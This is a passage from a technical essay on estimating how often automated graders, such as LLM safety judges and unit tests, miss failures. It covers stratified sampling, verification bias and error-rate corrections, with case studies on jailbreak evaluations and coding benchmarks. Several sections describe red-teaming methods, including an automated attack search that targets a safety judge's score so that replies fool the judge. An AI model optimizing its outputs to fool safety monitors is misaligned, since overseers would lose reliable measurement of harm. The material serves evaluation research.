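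Placing the missed failures in the middle row is also an assumption. If the grader passes them confidently, they are in the bottom row instead. The developer can form strata from something other than the grader's own score, such as the conversation's topic or a different grader's verdict. This is better when there is reason to think the grader is confidently wrong about some kind of output.

### Verification bias

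If outputs are sampled by verdict, raw counts of the labels give misleading error rates for the grader. Of the 500 outputs labelled in the 250–250 split, about 27 are harmful on average, and the grader flagged practically all of them, so its miss rate looks like zero when it is actually 40%. It also flagged 223 of the 473 fine outputs, so its false alarm rate looks like 47% when it is actually 0.5%.

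This distortion, called verification bias, arises because an output's chance of getting a label depended on the grader's verdict. Recording each output's probability of being selected, π, and counting each labelled output 1/π times corrects the bias. In the example, a flagged output counts 2.24 times and a passed one 398 times. The weighted false alarm rate is then about 0.5%, the correct value, and the weighted count of missed failures is right on average.

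Weighting corrects the miss rate only if the developer knows π, each output's probability of getting an expert label, and π is above zero for every output. When experts label only flagged outputs, π is zero for the rest, and no weighting can recover the miss rate. When reviewers pick whatever catches their eye, π is unknown. Weighting also doesn't remove chance error. In nine samples out of ten, the experts find no missed failure, so the weighted miss rate is still zero, and in the tenth, finding a single one raises it to about 87%.

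### Adding a correction to the cheap average

Besides helping to decide which outputs get a label, the grader's verdicts can enter the estimate. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example in which people would accept 73.3% of a question-answering system's replies. With 100 human labels, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 65% to 82%. An automatic rater can label 5,000 replies, giving a much narrower interval. But the rater is biased, with a true average of 70%, so its interval will almost certainly exclude 73.3%.

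Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

θ̂ = (average grader verdict on the whole pool) + (average of y − f over the labelled outputs)

where y is the expert's label and f the grader's verdict on the same output, both 1 for harmful and 0 for fine. The cheap average has almost no chance error because the pool is large, and the second term measures how far off the grader is. If the grader is usually right, y − f is nearly always zero, and a small random sample is enough to estimate its average well. In the case above, the combined interval is much narrower than the one from human labels alone and contains 73.3%.

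In the rare-failure example, the same method makes the estimate less precise. The cheap grader flags 0.56% of outputs. Each false alarm in the labelled sample contributes −1 to the correction and each miss contributes +1, and the pool contains 500 false alarms and 40 misses. With 500 random labels, the combined estimate has a standard error of 328 harmful outputs, compared with 141 for the expert labels alone.

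The usual fix is to multiply f by a weight λ in both places. Setting λ = 0 leaves the grader out, setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and a formula gives the best value in between. Here the best λ is about 0.11, so each flag counts as about a ninth of a harmful output, which is roughly the grader's precision. The standard error then drops to 137, only 3% lower than without the grader, even though the grader agrees with the experts on 99.46% of outputs.

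Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the method separately within strata, with a different λ for each, and combine the results using the stratum weights. They do this because a grader may be reliable on some questions, such as the capital of France, and poor on others, such as the best way to cook a hamburger. They prove that, for estimating an average from large samples, the stratified version is never less precise than the unstratified one. But stratifying does not solve the problem of rare failures for a yes-or-no grader. If the strata are the grader's verdicts, f is the same for every output in a stratum, so the two terms containing f cancel and only the stratified mean of the costly labels is left.

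Kim uses a more general estimator, which allows for unequal selection probabilities:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ_i [ m_i + (δ_i / π_i)(y_i − m_i) ]

N is the number of outputs in the pool, m_i is the human rating predicted for output i from the LLM judge's rating, δ_i is 1 if a person rated that output and 0 if not, and π_i is the probability of selecting it for human rating. Every output contributes its prediction, and each output that a person rated also contributes a correction, scaled up to represent similar unrated outputs. This estimator is called doubly robust because it stays valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The person running the evaluation sets the selection probabilities and therefore knows them, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

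Kim aims to tell people how many human ratings to buy before they start a study. The number depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough, but if it rates only 400, the study needs 100. However many items the judge rates, the study still needs at least 1 − R² times the original number of human ratings. If R² is 0.8 in one half of the items and 0.3 in the other, the cheapest design needs 33 human ratings in the first half and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. A careless split needs 195 for the same precision.

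In the example pool, R² is only 0.06. A developer would still have to buy about 9,400 expert labels to match the precision of labeling 10,000 random outputs, about ten of which would be harmful.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another approach starts from the flagged share and works backwards through the grader's error rates. Solving the equation from the first section for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

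prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As before, the correct error rates give an estimate of 100 harmful outputs, but assuming a specificity of 99.4% instead of 99.5% gives −67. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the developer assumes a sensitivity of 50% instead of 60%, the estimate is 121, and at 70% it is 86.

Shen and colleagues derive the bias that results from fixing a grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate at slightly wrong values. The bias from an error in sensitivity is prevalence / (1 − prevalence) times the bias from an equal error in the false alarm rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the error in the false alarm rate therefore causes 999 times as much bias.

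A few hundred labels are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate for this purpose. Suppose the experts label 500 random fine outputs and the developer knows the grader's sensitivity exactly. If the grader flagged none of the 500, the corrected estimate is 933 harmful outputs. One false alarm gives 602, two give 268, and three give −67. About 46% of samples would contain three or more false alarms and so give a negative estimate, and no possible sample gives an estimate near the true count of 100.

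The formulas in Shen and colleagues' paper also show that knowing both error rates exactly would reduce the standard error in the example from 141 to about 38. If the developer has to estimate the error rates from the same 500 labels, the standard error is 137 again, since the best methods of this kind all have the same precision in large samples. So the grader's 100,000 verdicts contain plenty of information about prevalence, but the developer can't use most of it without outside knowledge of the false alarm rate.

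Shen and colleagues estimate prevalence and both error rates together, by finding the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely. They restrict each error rate to an interval that, based on the labelled data, has a 75% probability of containing it. This restriction adds a little bias to the estimates but makes them vary less. In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from a chatbot, the method had up to about 9% lower squared error than competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when applied within strata of judge confidence. The largest gains came when labels were scarce.

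But the bounds can't be more informative than the labels used to set them. If 500 randomly chosen, labeled outputs include two false alarms and no harmful outputs, the allowed false alarm rate runs from about 0.24% to 1.0%, and the allowed sensitivity from 12.5% to 87.5%. Any prevalence from zero to well over 1% fits. The method should be more useful when tight bounds come from a separate, long record of an unchanged grader.

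### A test on four labelled pools

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these techniques in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using datasets that people had already fully labelled. They hid the labels and let each method reveal a limited number, usually a quarter. They repeated this thousands of times and calculated each method's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its estimate and the result from the full set of labels.

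Three of the pools contain human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies: AlpacaFarm with 648 pairs, Chatbot Arena with 2,870 and HelpSteer3 with 2,017. Two LLM judges scored each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of which reply came first. The fourth pool, AttributedQA, contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, with human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supports the answer and scores from an existing automatic checker.

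Sorting the items into ten bins by score, and labelling items from each bin in proportion to its size, produced most of the benefit. Without the bins, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference pools and nearly three times as high for some of the AttributedQA systems. To check that the scores were responsible, Liu and colleagues shuffled them among the items, and the benefit disappeared.

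With score bins in place, a linear correction added little because both used the same information. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible fixed linear correction using all the hidden labels, and even this reduced the squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27%. A real team has to fit the correction to the few labels it has, which often made the estimate slightly worse. Without score bins, a fitted linear correction reduced the error by 5% to 38% on the preference pools.

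Unequal allocation had larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues used the uncertainty of the automatic scores to estimate how much the human labels would vary in each bin, then shifted labels toward the bins where they expected more variation. Compared with proportional labelling, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

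In the worst case, one system's top bin had scores of almost exactly 1, so the method treated the human verdicts there as almost uniform and cut the bin's labels from 25 to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers. When Liu and colleagues made the scores more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations, and when they made them less confident, it fell in 20.

A team can also label some cases in a pilot round and use the results to decide where the remaining labels go. When the pilot used about a fifth of the labels, the best version averaged the pilot's suggested allocation with the one based on scores. It beat the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems but in only one of eight configurations on the preference pools. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88.09 to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. When the pilot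 alone set the allocation, coverage fell to between 75.24 and 91.22%. Score-based allocations fixed in advance had coverage of 93.75 to 95.08%.

Part of the problem was bias, because the pilot's outcomes influenced how much weight its own labels got. The rest came from the estimated uncertainty. For a related unbiased estimator that also used a pilot, the estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55 to 75% of the true variance, so most samples gave intervals that were too narrow and a few gave very wide ones.

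Lower error on individual systems didn't guarantee better decisions either. At 250 labels per system, the score-based allocation was more accurate for most systems, but it picked the best of the 19 in 97.21% of runs, compared with 99.07% for proportional labelling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional labelling in five to ten score bins and the plain stratified mean, and adding anything more elaborate only when it has been shown to help on similar data.

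### What carries over to rare failures

All of these targets are common outcomes, such as which of two replies people prefer, and the advice to label in proportion to bin size does not carry over to rare failures. Suppose the example pool is split into ten equal bins with 50 labels in each, and the riskiest bin holds 90 of the 100 harmful outputs. The standard error is 141, the same as for a plain random sample, because proportional labelling removes only the variation between bins. The riskiest bin has 0.9% harmful outputs and the others have about 0.01%, a difference that is negligible compared with the variation inside the riskiest bin.

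Giving half the labels to the riskiest bin lowers the standard error to 85. When failures are rare, almost all the gain from sampling therefore comes from unequal allocation, which Liu and colleagues found could backfire. Their explanation applies even more strongly here, because a method that assigns few labels to outputs the grader is sure about will assign hardly any to those where the grader could be confidently missing failures.

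The problem with confidence intervals is much worse in the 250–250 split. When the experts find no missed failure, the estimated variance among the passed outputs is zero, and the usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 44 to 76. The true value is 100, and the usual interval contains it in only about one sample in ten, when an expert happens to find a miss. Hofer and colleagues note that the usual interval breaks down when the sample is small and the true rate is near zero, and they used an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the comparison with classical methods in their own experiments. An exact upper limit for each stratum is also valid here, but it again allows up to about 1,200 missed failures.

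### Three validation samples in practice

Search engine researchers increasingly use LLMs to judge which documents are relevant to which queries. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues compared several ways of forming strata for estimating how well these judgments agree with people's. The LLM's judgment predicted its errors better than the probability it assigned to that judgment, and stratifying on the judgment cut the number of human labels needed by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling.

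The stopping point was a margin of error of 0.05 in average disagreement or kappa. That is reasonable when relevance is common and the goal is to measure typical agreement. But when failures are rare, a margin of 0.05 is too wide to distinguish the grader in the example, whose average disagreement is 0.0054, from one that never flags anything, whose average disagreement is 0.001.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validated the LLM judges in a benchmark that asks models to find equations for scientific data. For each of three kinds of score, they took 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the score levels the judge had assigned. Five experts labeled all 135 items without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kappa between the judge and the experts' majority label was between 0.77 and 0.84, comparable to agreement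 among the experts.

Spreading the sample over the judge's levels keeps common scores from crowding out unusual ones, but as Huang and colleagues point out, the resulting kappas describe this sample and not the benchmark as a whole. To get a benchmark-wide agreement rate, they would have to weight each level by how often the judge assigns it. Even an evenly spread sample can't test a judge on cases that hardly occur. They had to merge the lowest level of one score with the next one up because the judge had assigned the lowest on only about two tasks. The check also covered only nine of the fourteen models the benchmark now tests.

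Weighting makes a large difference in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026). Three LLMs translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by a preliminary risk score, based on how unusual the Pali was and how far each translation diverged from the source and from the other two models' translations. A panel of three stronger LLMs, which could consult a published human translation, then judged 500 translations from each of six strata.

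| Stratum | Translations | Major errors in the 500 judged | Estimated major errors in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 1.8% | 167 |

Estimating the rate of major errors from only the 500 riskiest translations gives more than 25%. Counting all 3,000 judged translations equally gives 6.9%. Weighting each stratum by its size gives 2.9%, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.5%. By the weighted estimate, the fifth of translations rated safest contains more major errors than the riskiest 500, and the riskiest 20% contains only 40% of all major errors.

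The labels came from LLMs, so the 2.9% estimates how often the panel would find a major error. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations by hand. The panel caught 85 of the 91 major errors that Metzger found, but it also called 32 of the other 409 translations major errors. That false alarm rate of 7.8% is higher than the 2.9%, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a negative prevalence.

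The explanation is that Metzger chose those 500 to include many borderline cases, and the panel must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary translations. How many fewer is unknown, and the estimated share of major errors depends heavily on it. If the panel's false alarm rate on the whole collection is 1%, the true share is about 2.1%. If the rate is 2%, the share is about 1%. Measuring the rate would require experts to label a random sample from each of the six strata, including those where the panel found almost nothing wrong.

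## Graders compared with people on outputs already collected

Most published evidence about automated graders comes from comparing their verdicts with human labels on outputs that a team has already collected and graded automatically. People label some of these outputs, usually a few hundred, and the team reports how often the grader agrees with them, often along with kappa or precision. This takes labelling time but no new experiment. The result depends heavily on which outputs people label and on what their instructions count as a failure.

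Earlier studies reported that LLM safety judges closely matched human raters on fixed test sets of harmful and harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March 2026 study whose precision correction is described above, tested judges on replies from models under deliberate attack, which is one of the main uses of these judges in research.

### Safety judges on attacked models

The researchers picked 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests, and gave them to four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They prompted each model in five ways. They asked directly several times, asked up to 10,000 times with small random spelling changes, and had a second model keep rewording the request. The other two ways were automated searches for extra text that makes a model more likely to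 comply. One search used a safety judge's score as its target, so it could succeed by finding replies that fool the judge.

An automatic judge called StrongREJECT then scored the outputs, and people labelled only the 6,642 it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and paid contractors to label the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a reply counted as harmful.

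They compared these labels with the verdicts of four other safety judges, all from 2024. Most of the labelled replies were harmless, so for this comparison they drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of model and prompting method, 2,746 in total. Random guessing would be right on half of them. The judges were right on 57% on average, or 53% according to a figure caption in the same paper. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of the replies to direct requests from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

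A judge can do badly just because its threshold is in the wrong place, which would be easy to fix. The researchers therefore also measured each judge's AUC, the ranking measure introduced earlier, which doesn't depend on any threshold. One judge, JailJudge, had AUCs from 0.48 to 0.64 on the Llama model's replies, depending on the prompting method. Guessing gives 0.5, so no threshold would make JailJudge useful on these replies.

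A common precaution is to run several judges and trust the verdict when they agree. To test this, the researchers scored the agreement on each reply as

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that flag the reply. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. They averaged this score over the replies to each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy on the same replies. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

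The researchers also published a stress test for future judges, made up of the 971 replies (about 35% of the balanced set) on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. If each judge were right 55% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the share would be about 24%. To see whether such replies are also hard for a judge that had no part in choosing them, they left out one judge at a time and picked the replies that the other three all got wrong. A judge that was right 59% of the time overall was right on only 30% of these, and another fell from 51% to 23%. The judges evidently tend to make the same mistakes, so adding another of the same kind to a panel won't help much.

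### Correcting success rates for precision

Researchers usually count an attack as successful on a given request if the judge flags any of the model's replies. As the search formula showed, this inflates the success rate of methods that sample heavily, whether or not their replies are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each method's success rate by the judge's precision on that method's outputs. In one case, repeated sampling with random spelling changes had the highest success rate of all the methods before the correction and the lowest after it.

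Correcting for replies wrongly flagged as harmful can reverse the ranking of two methods. In a hypothetical case, one method appears to succeed on 90% of requests, but only 15% of its flagged replies are really harmful, so its corrected rate is 13.5%. Another appears to succeed on only 50% of requests, but 40% of its flagged replies are really harmful, so its corrected rate is 20%.

The correction is rough because precision is measured per reply and success rate per request. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the judge flags ten replies to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, as long as the judge's mistakes are independent. Multiplying the success rate by 22% would then badly understate how often the method succeeds. The researchers use this reasoning to recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring a model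 broken. But if the judge's false flags cluster on certain requests, ten flags on one of them are hardly better evidence than one, so someone has to read the flagged replies.

### What the human labels leave out

StrongREJECT had flagged every labelled reply in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which is an extreme case of verification bias. The researchers defend the choice on cost, since nearly all attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text, and labelling thousands of those would have used up the budget while turning up few disagreements. That is a fair reason, but the choice changes the meaning of the headline finding.

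Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful. Another judge guesses at random on those 1,000 and correctly passes the other 9,000, which are all harmless. This judge would be right half the time in the balanced test, but right on 95% of the full 10,000, with a false alarm rate of 4%. The balanced test contains only replies that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the easy refusals that make up most of what a judge normally grades. However, the second judge's precision is 22% with or without the easy refusals, because it flags none of them. This objection therefore weakens the comparison with a coin flip much more than it weakens the finding that judges inflate success rates.

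Any failures that StrongREJECT missed would be among the 9,000 replies it did not flag. If 2% of those were harmful, it would have missed 180 harmful replies and found 220, a miss rate of 45%. The study has no labels that could be used to check for such misses.

The label "harmful" also means only that the model was trying to comply, so the researchers applied it even to instructions that would fail in practice. A judge designed to assess whether a reply would really help someone do damage will disagree with some of these labels even when it works as intended. If only usable replies count as harmful, the true precision of the flags is presumably even lower than the labels imply.

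Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 in others (the two batches add up to 6,642), and the number of prompting methods as both four and five. The most important error is in the description of the data, which swaps the percentages by giving 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The paper also notes that the counts fall with each step up the harm scale, which fits 22% of replies being harmful. StrongREJECT would have been a decent judge if 78% had been harmful, but with 22% harmful, nearly four out of five of its flags were false.

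As a partial remedy, the researchers offer a benchmark of the 41 requests that the judges graded most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. They measured that accuracy on the same data they used to choose the requests, so part of the improvement is probably luck. The benchmark also has a different mix of cases, and the hard-to-judge requests it leaves out may be the ones that matter.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 538 plain Chinese queries and 8,877 disguised versions to four large models, gave all 37,660 replies a reference label, and checked seven safety judges against those labels. No judge had both the lowest miss rate and the lowest false alarm rate. But most of the reference labels came from several models voting together, and three experts audited only subsets. If those models and the judges overlook the same kind of harm, the comparison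 won't reveal it. The comparison also includes the disguised queries, where 12 to 30% of replies were unsafe. On the plain queries, only 0.93% to 3.35% were unsafe, or 5 to 18 replies per model, which is too few to estimate any judge's miss rate reliably.

### Miss rates with the wrong denominator

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, December 2025) tested three leading models on harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the 1,440 replies, and two experts labelled 270 of them. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for the judge, and describes the first as one missed violation in every ten.

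Both rates have the wrong denominator. The paper reports 234 matches, 26 misses, 10 false alarms and a precision of 94.4%. Because the precision is rounded, a few different tables of counts fit these figures, but only one also gives the reported kappa of 0.692.

| | Unsafe (experts) | Safe (experts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls it unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge calls it safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
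| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The 9.6% is 26 misses out of all 270 replies. A miss rate is the share of unsafe replies that were missed, which here is 26 of 193, or 13.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 19%. The false alarm rate changes more, from 3.7% (10 of all 270 replies) to 13% (10 of the 77 safe replies).

The kappa is also described incorrectly. Said and Sani present 0.692 as the agreement between their two experts, but the table gives that value for the agreement between the judge and the experts. That leaves no figure for how well the experts agreed with each other.

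Dividing misses by all replies, instead of by unsafe replies only, makes a modest difference to the miss rate in this sample because 71% of the replies were unsafe. The difference is much larger when failures are rare. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and the judge misses every harmful one, dividing by all replies gives a miss rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 100%.

In the same paper, Said and Sani also had GPT-4o judge 150 of the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. They conclude that the Gemini judge is biased towards a related model. The percentages fit 50 replies per model, in which case the judges' counts differed by four replies, 13 against 9. The bias may be real, but this is weak evidence for it.

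In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), GPT-4o-mini judged two small models' replies on AIRBench, a safety benchmark of 5,694 prompts. One of the two authors then scored 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them (kappa 0.598). The author found 96 failures, of which the judge missed 23 (24%). The judge also flagged 17 of the 104 replies the author considered fine, and gave all 17 the label it used for replies that hadn't properly refused. The author agreed every time the judge labeled a reply plainly harmful.

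Broadwater and Broadwater warn that most of the benchmark's categories have too few examples in the sample for separate estimates. With 96 failures and 314 categories, most categories can't have had even one failure. The overall miss rate of 24% is therefore an average over the kinds of failure that happened to be in the sample, and the rate for any particular kind could be much higher or lower.

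The sample of 200 can't have been a simple random draw from the replies either, because the judge flagged 45% of it but only 7.5% of one model's replies and 0.63% of the other's in the main experiments. The sample's 16% false alarm rate can't apply to the main experiments, since a judge that wrongly flagged 16% of acceptable replies would flag far more than 0.63% of all replies. The misses are more worrying. The author found 23 failures (21%) among the 110 sampled replies that the judge had passed. If the share among passed replies in the main experiments were only a tenth of that, the second model's true failure rate would be about 2.6%, four times the reported figure. When a judge flags very few replies, the true failure rate depends almost entirely on how many of the passed replies are failures, and the check provides little information about that.

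### Judges that approve almost everything

Safety judges tested on attacked models flag too much, but on other tasks LLM judges flag too little. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged all the feedback, including their own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, which took about 200 hours for five of the six sets.

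Most of the judges wrongly flagged less than 4% of the valid feedback (the false alarm rate) but missed more than 75% of the invalid feedback (the miss rate).

Overall accuracy barely reflects how much invalid feedback a judge misses. The experts labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback and found 453 invalid, or 7.6%. A judge that recognises 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid is right about 91% of the time, compared with 92% for a judge that approves everything.

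Better models were not clearly better judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback. On the labelled set, that is about 240 correct rejections and 890 wrong ones. The Singapore team adds in its summary, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, that a high rank in public chatbot comparisons did not predict good judging. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

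Voting made the problem worse in one respect, because the few judges that detected an error were outvoted. When at least eight of the 14 judges had to agree that a piece of feedback was valid or invalid, the panel caught only 19% of the invalid pieces. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting feedback when at least four judges called it invalid, which caught 31% of the invalid pieces and still recognised 95.5% of the valid ones. They needed the human labels to choose the threshold of four.

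Their last method estimates only the share of a model's feedback that is valid, without identifying individual errors. It uses the relation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. With 14 models writing and 14 judging, there are 196 approval rates. From these and human labels for a few of the models, the method estimates 42 unknowns (each writer's share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates). With five labelled sets, the largest error in the estimated share was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-objection rule and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

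Judging a model's average quality is therefore much easier than finding its mistakes. An estimate within 1.2 points is very good for choosing between two models, but it doesn't help a student who receives wrong feedback, since even the best voting rule let through about 69% of the invalid pieces of feedback.

The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback. This held well enough across six models doing one task on the same programs, but the 13-point difference between two models for HarmBench's judge is a reason to doubt it elsewhere. In the Singapore data, 7.6% of the feedback was invalid, so an error of one or two percentage points was tolerable. If only 0.1% were invalid, the same error would be 10 to 20 times the quantity being estimated.

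### Unit tests and maintainers

Unit tests are cheap graders too, and although they look more objective than an LLM judge, they make the same two kinds of error. They can reject a correct patch (a false alarm) or accept a bad one (a miss). Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed, plus others that check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model has no access to any of these tests.

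OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that looked for false alarms. It covered the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. In 59.4% of these problems, the tests or the description had serious faults.

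The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch that calls it something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description doesn't require. One such problem came from a change that fixed three separate issues. Its description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

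The 59.4% is a share of the problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are naturally more common. It comes to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark has serious faults. Auditing the other 362 problems would show whether the tests let bad patches through, but OpenAI didn't do this. As in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people examined only the outputs that the grader had called failures, so neither study shows how many failures the grader missed.

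The audit also found a less obvious kind of grading error. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which it apparently remembered from the project's release notes. A pass like that is evidence of what was in the training data but only weak evidence of programming skill.

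METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with staff review to find failures the tests missed. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmer's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong.

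Zero out of four is weak evidence, since the 95% upper bound on the share of test-passing patches that are mergeable is 53%. The reviewers also weren't maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR estimated that the patches that passed would each need about 26 minutes of human work, while the original programmers took 1.3 hours on average, so most of the work was done.

The maintainer study from 2026 is larger and better. Maintainers read 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR estimated an average gap of 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7) between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would merge. Without the 0.68 adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions, the gap is 35 points.

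Nearly a third of the raw gap depends on 47 human patches, and METR notes that its intervals don't include the uncertainty from this. Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, so the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and an adjusted score of 50% could be from 43% to 63%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones and never accept a bad patch. Either assumption could be somewhat wrong, but only a large error would close a gap of this size.

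The maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from untidy code to not solving the issue, so whether a rejected patch counts as a grader's miss depends on the definition of failure. Unit tests are meant to measure the right thing if failure means code that doesn't work, and some of the rejections are then irrelevant. But if failure includes any code the project can't use, even carefully written tests will miss a lot of it.

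METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject, and checked this assumption on 31 such patches covering 27 issues. Maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the issues. This result can be consistent with the many faulty tests in the audit, because a faulty test gives a wrong grade only when it rejects a correct patch, and models often write incorrect patches anyway. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

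Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgment into the grader for its FrontierCode benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a patch passes only if it has no fault that would make a maintainer block it in review. The first version had 150 tasks, and maintainers spent about 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description, the grader combines hidden tests with the maintainers' written criteria, which cover behaviour, regressions, style and project conventions. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, but this is hard to interpret without SWE-Bench Pro's own rate. If the rate means the share of passing patches that are bad, and that share is half on SWE-Bench Pro, it would still be roughly a tenth on FrontierCode.

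The October 2026 version has 43% more of these blocking criteria, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Many of them test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in neighbouring code. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The drop can't be attributed to the grader alone, because the tasks also became larger and came from more projects.

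The reference solutions also differ more often from the patch the project merged, in 80% of the new tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged patches, and an automated audit found a security hole in one, which Cognition reported to the project. Maintainers' decisions, which are the reference evaluation for SWE-bench and METR, evidently let some serious failures through too. Written criteria can catch these failures, but only those that someone anticipated when writing the task.

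### Rare failures in a random sample

Failures were common in the collections behind these miss rates. For example, they made up 71% of the 270 replies that Said and Sani's experts labelled and 7.6% of the Singapore feedback. Broadwater and Broadwater also compared two automated safety judges where failures were rare, using the replies that a model with a safety instruction gave to a second benchmark. The judges agreed on 98.8% of the replies, but the kappa was only 0.387. If both flagged equally often, each flagged about 1% of the replies, and the other judge also flagged about 40% of those. With either judge as the reference, the other would then have a miss rate of about 60%.

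A random sample does give a sound estimate of missed failures as a share of all outputs. The 9.6% that Said and Sani call a false negative rate is such a share. If experts label 270 random outputs and find none that the grader wrongly passed, then by the rule of three, missed failures make up at most about 1.1% of all outputs. When 5% of outputs are failures, this bound is useful because the grader can't be missing much more than a fifth of them. When 0.1% are failures, the same result could come from a grader that misses every one.

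Labeling a random sample of outputs is also a good way to find problems that nobody was looking for, because the selection doesn't depend on any grader's definition of failure. A sample of 270 has a 93% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of outputs. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the chance is 24%, so a team that wants to know whether its grader would catch such a fault will usually have to create examples deliberately.

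## Experiments that alter outputs or plant failures

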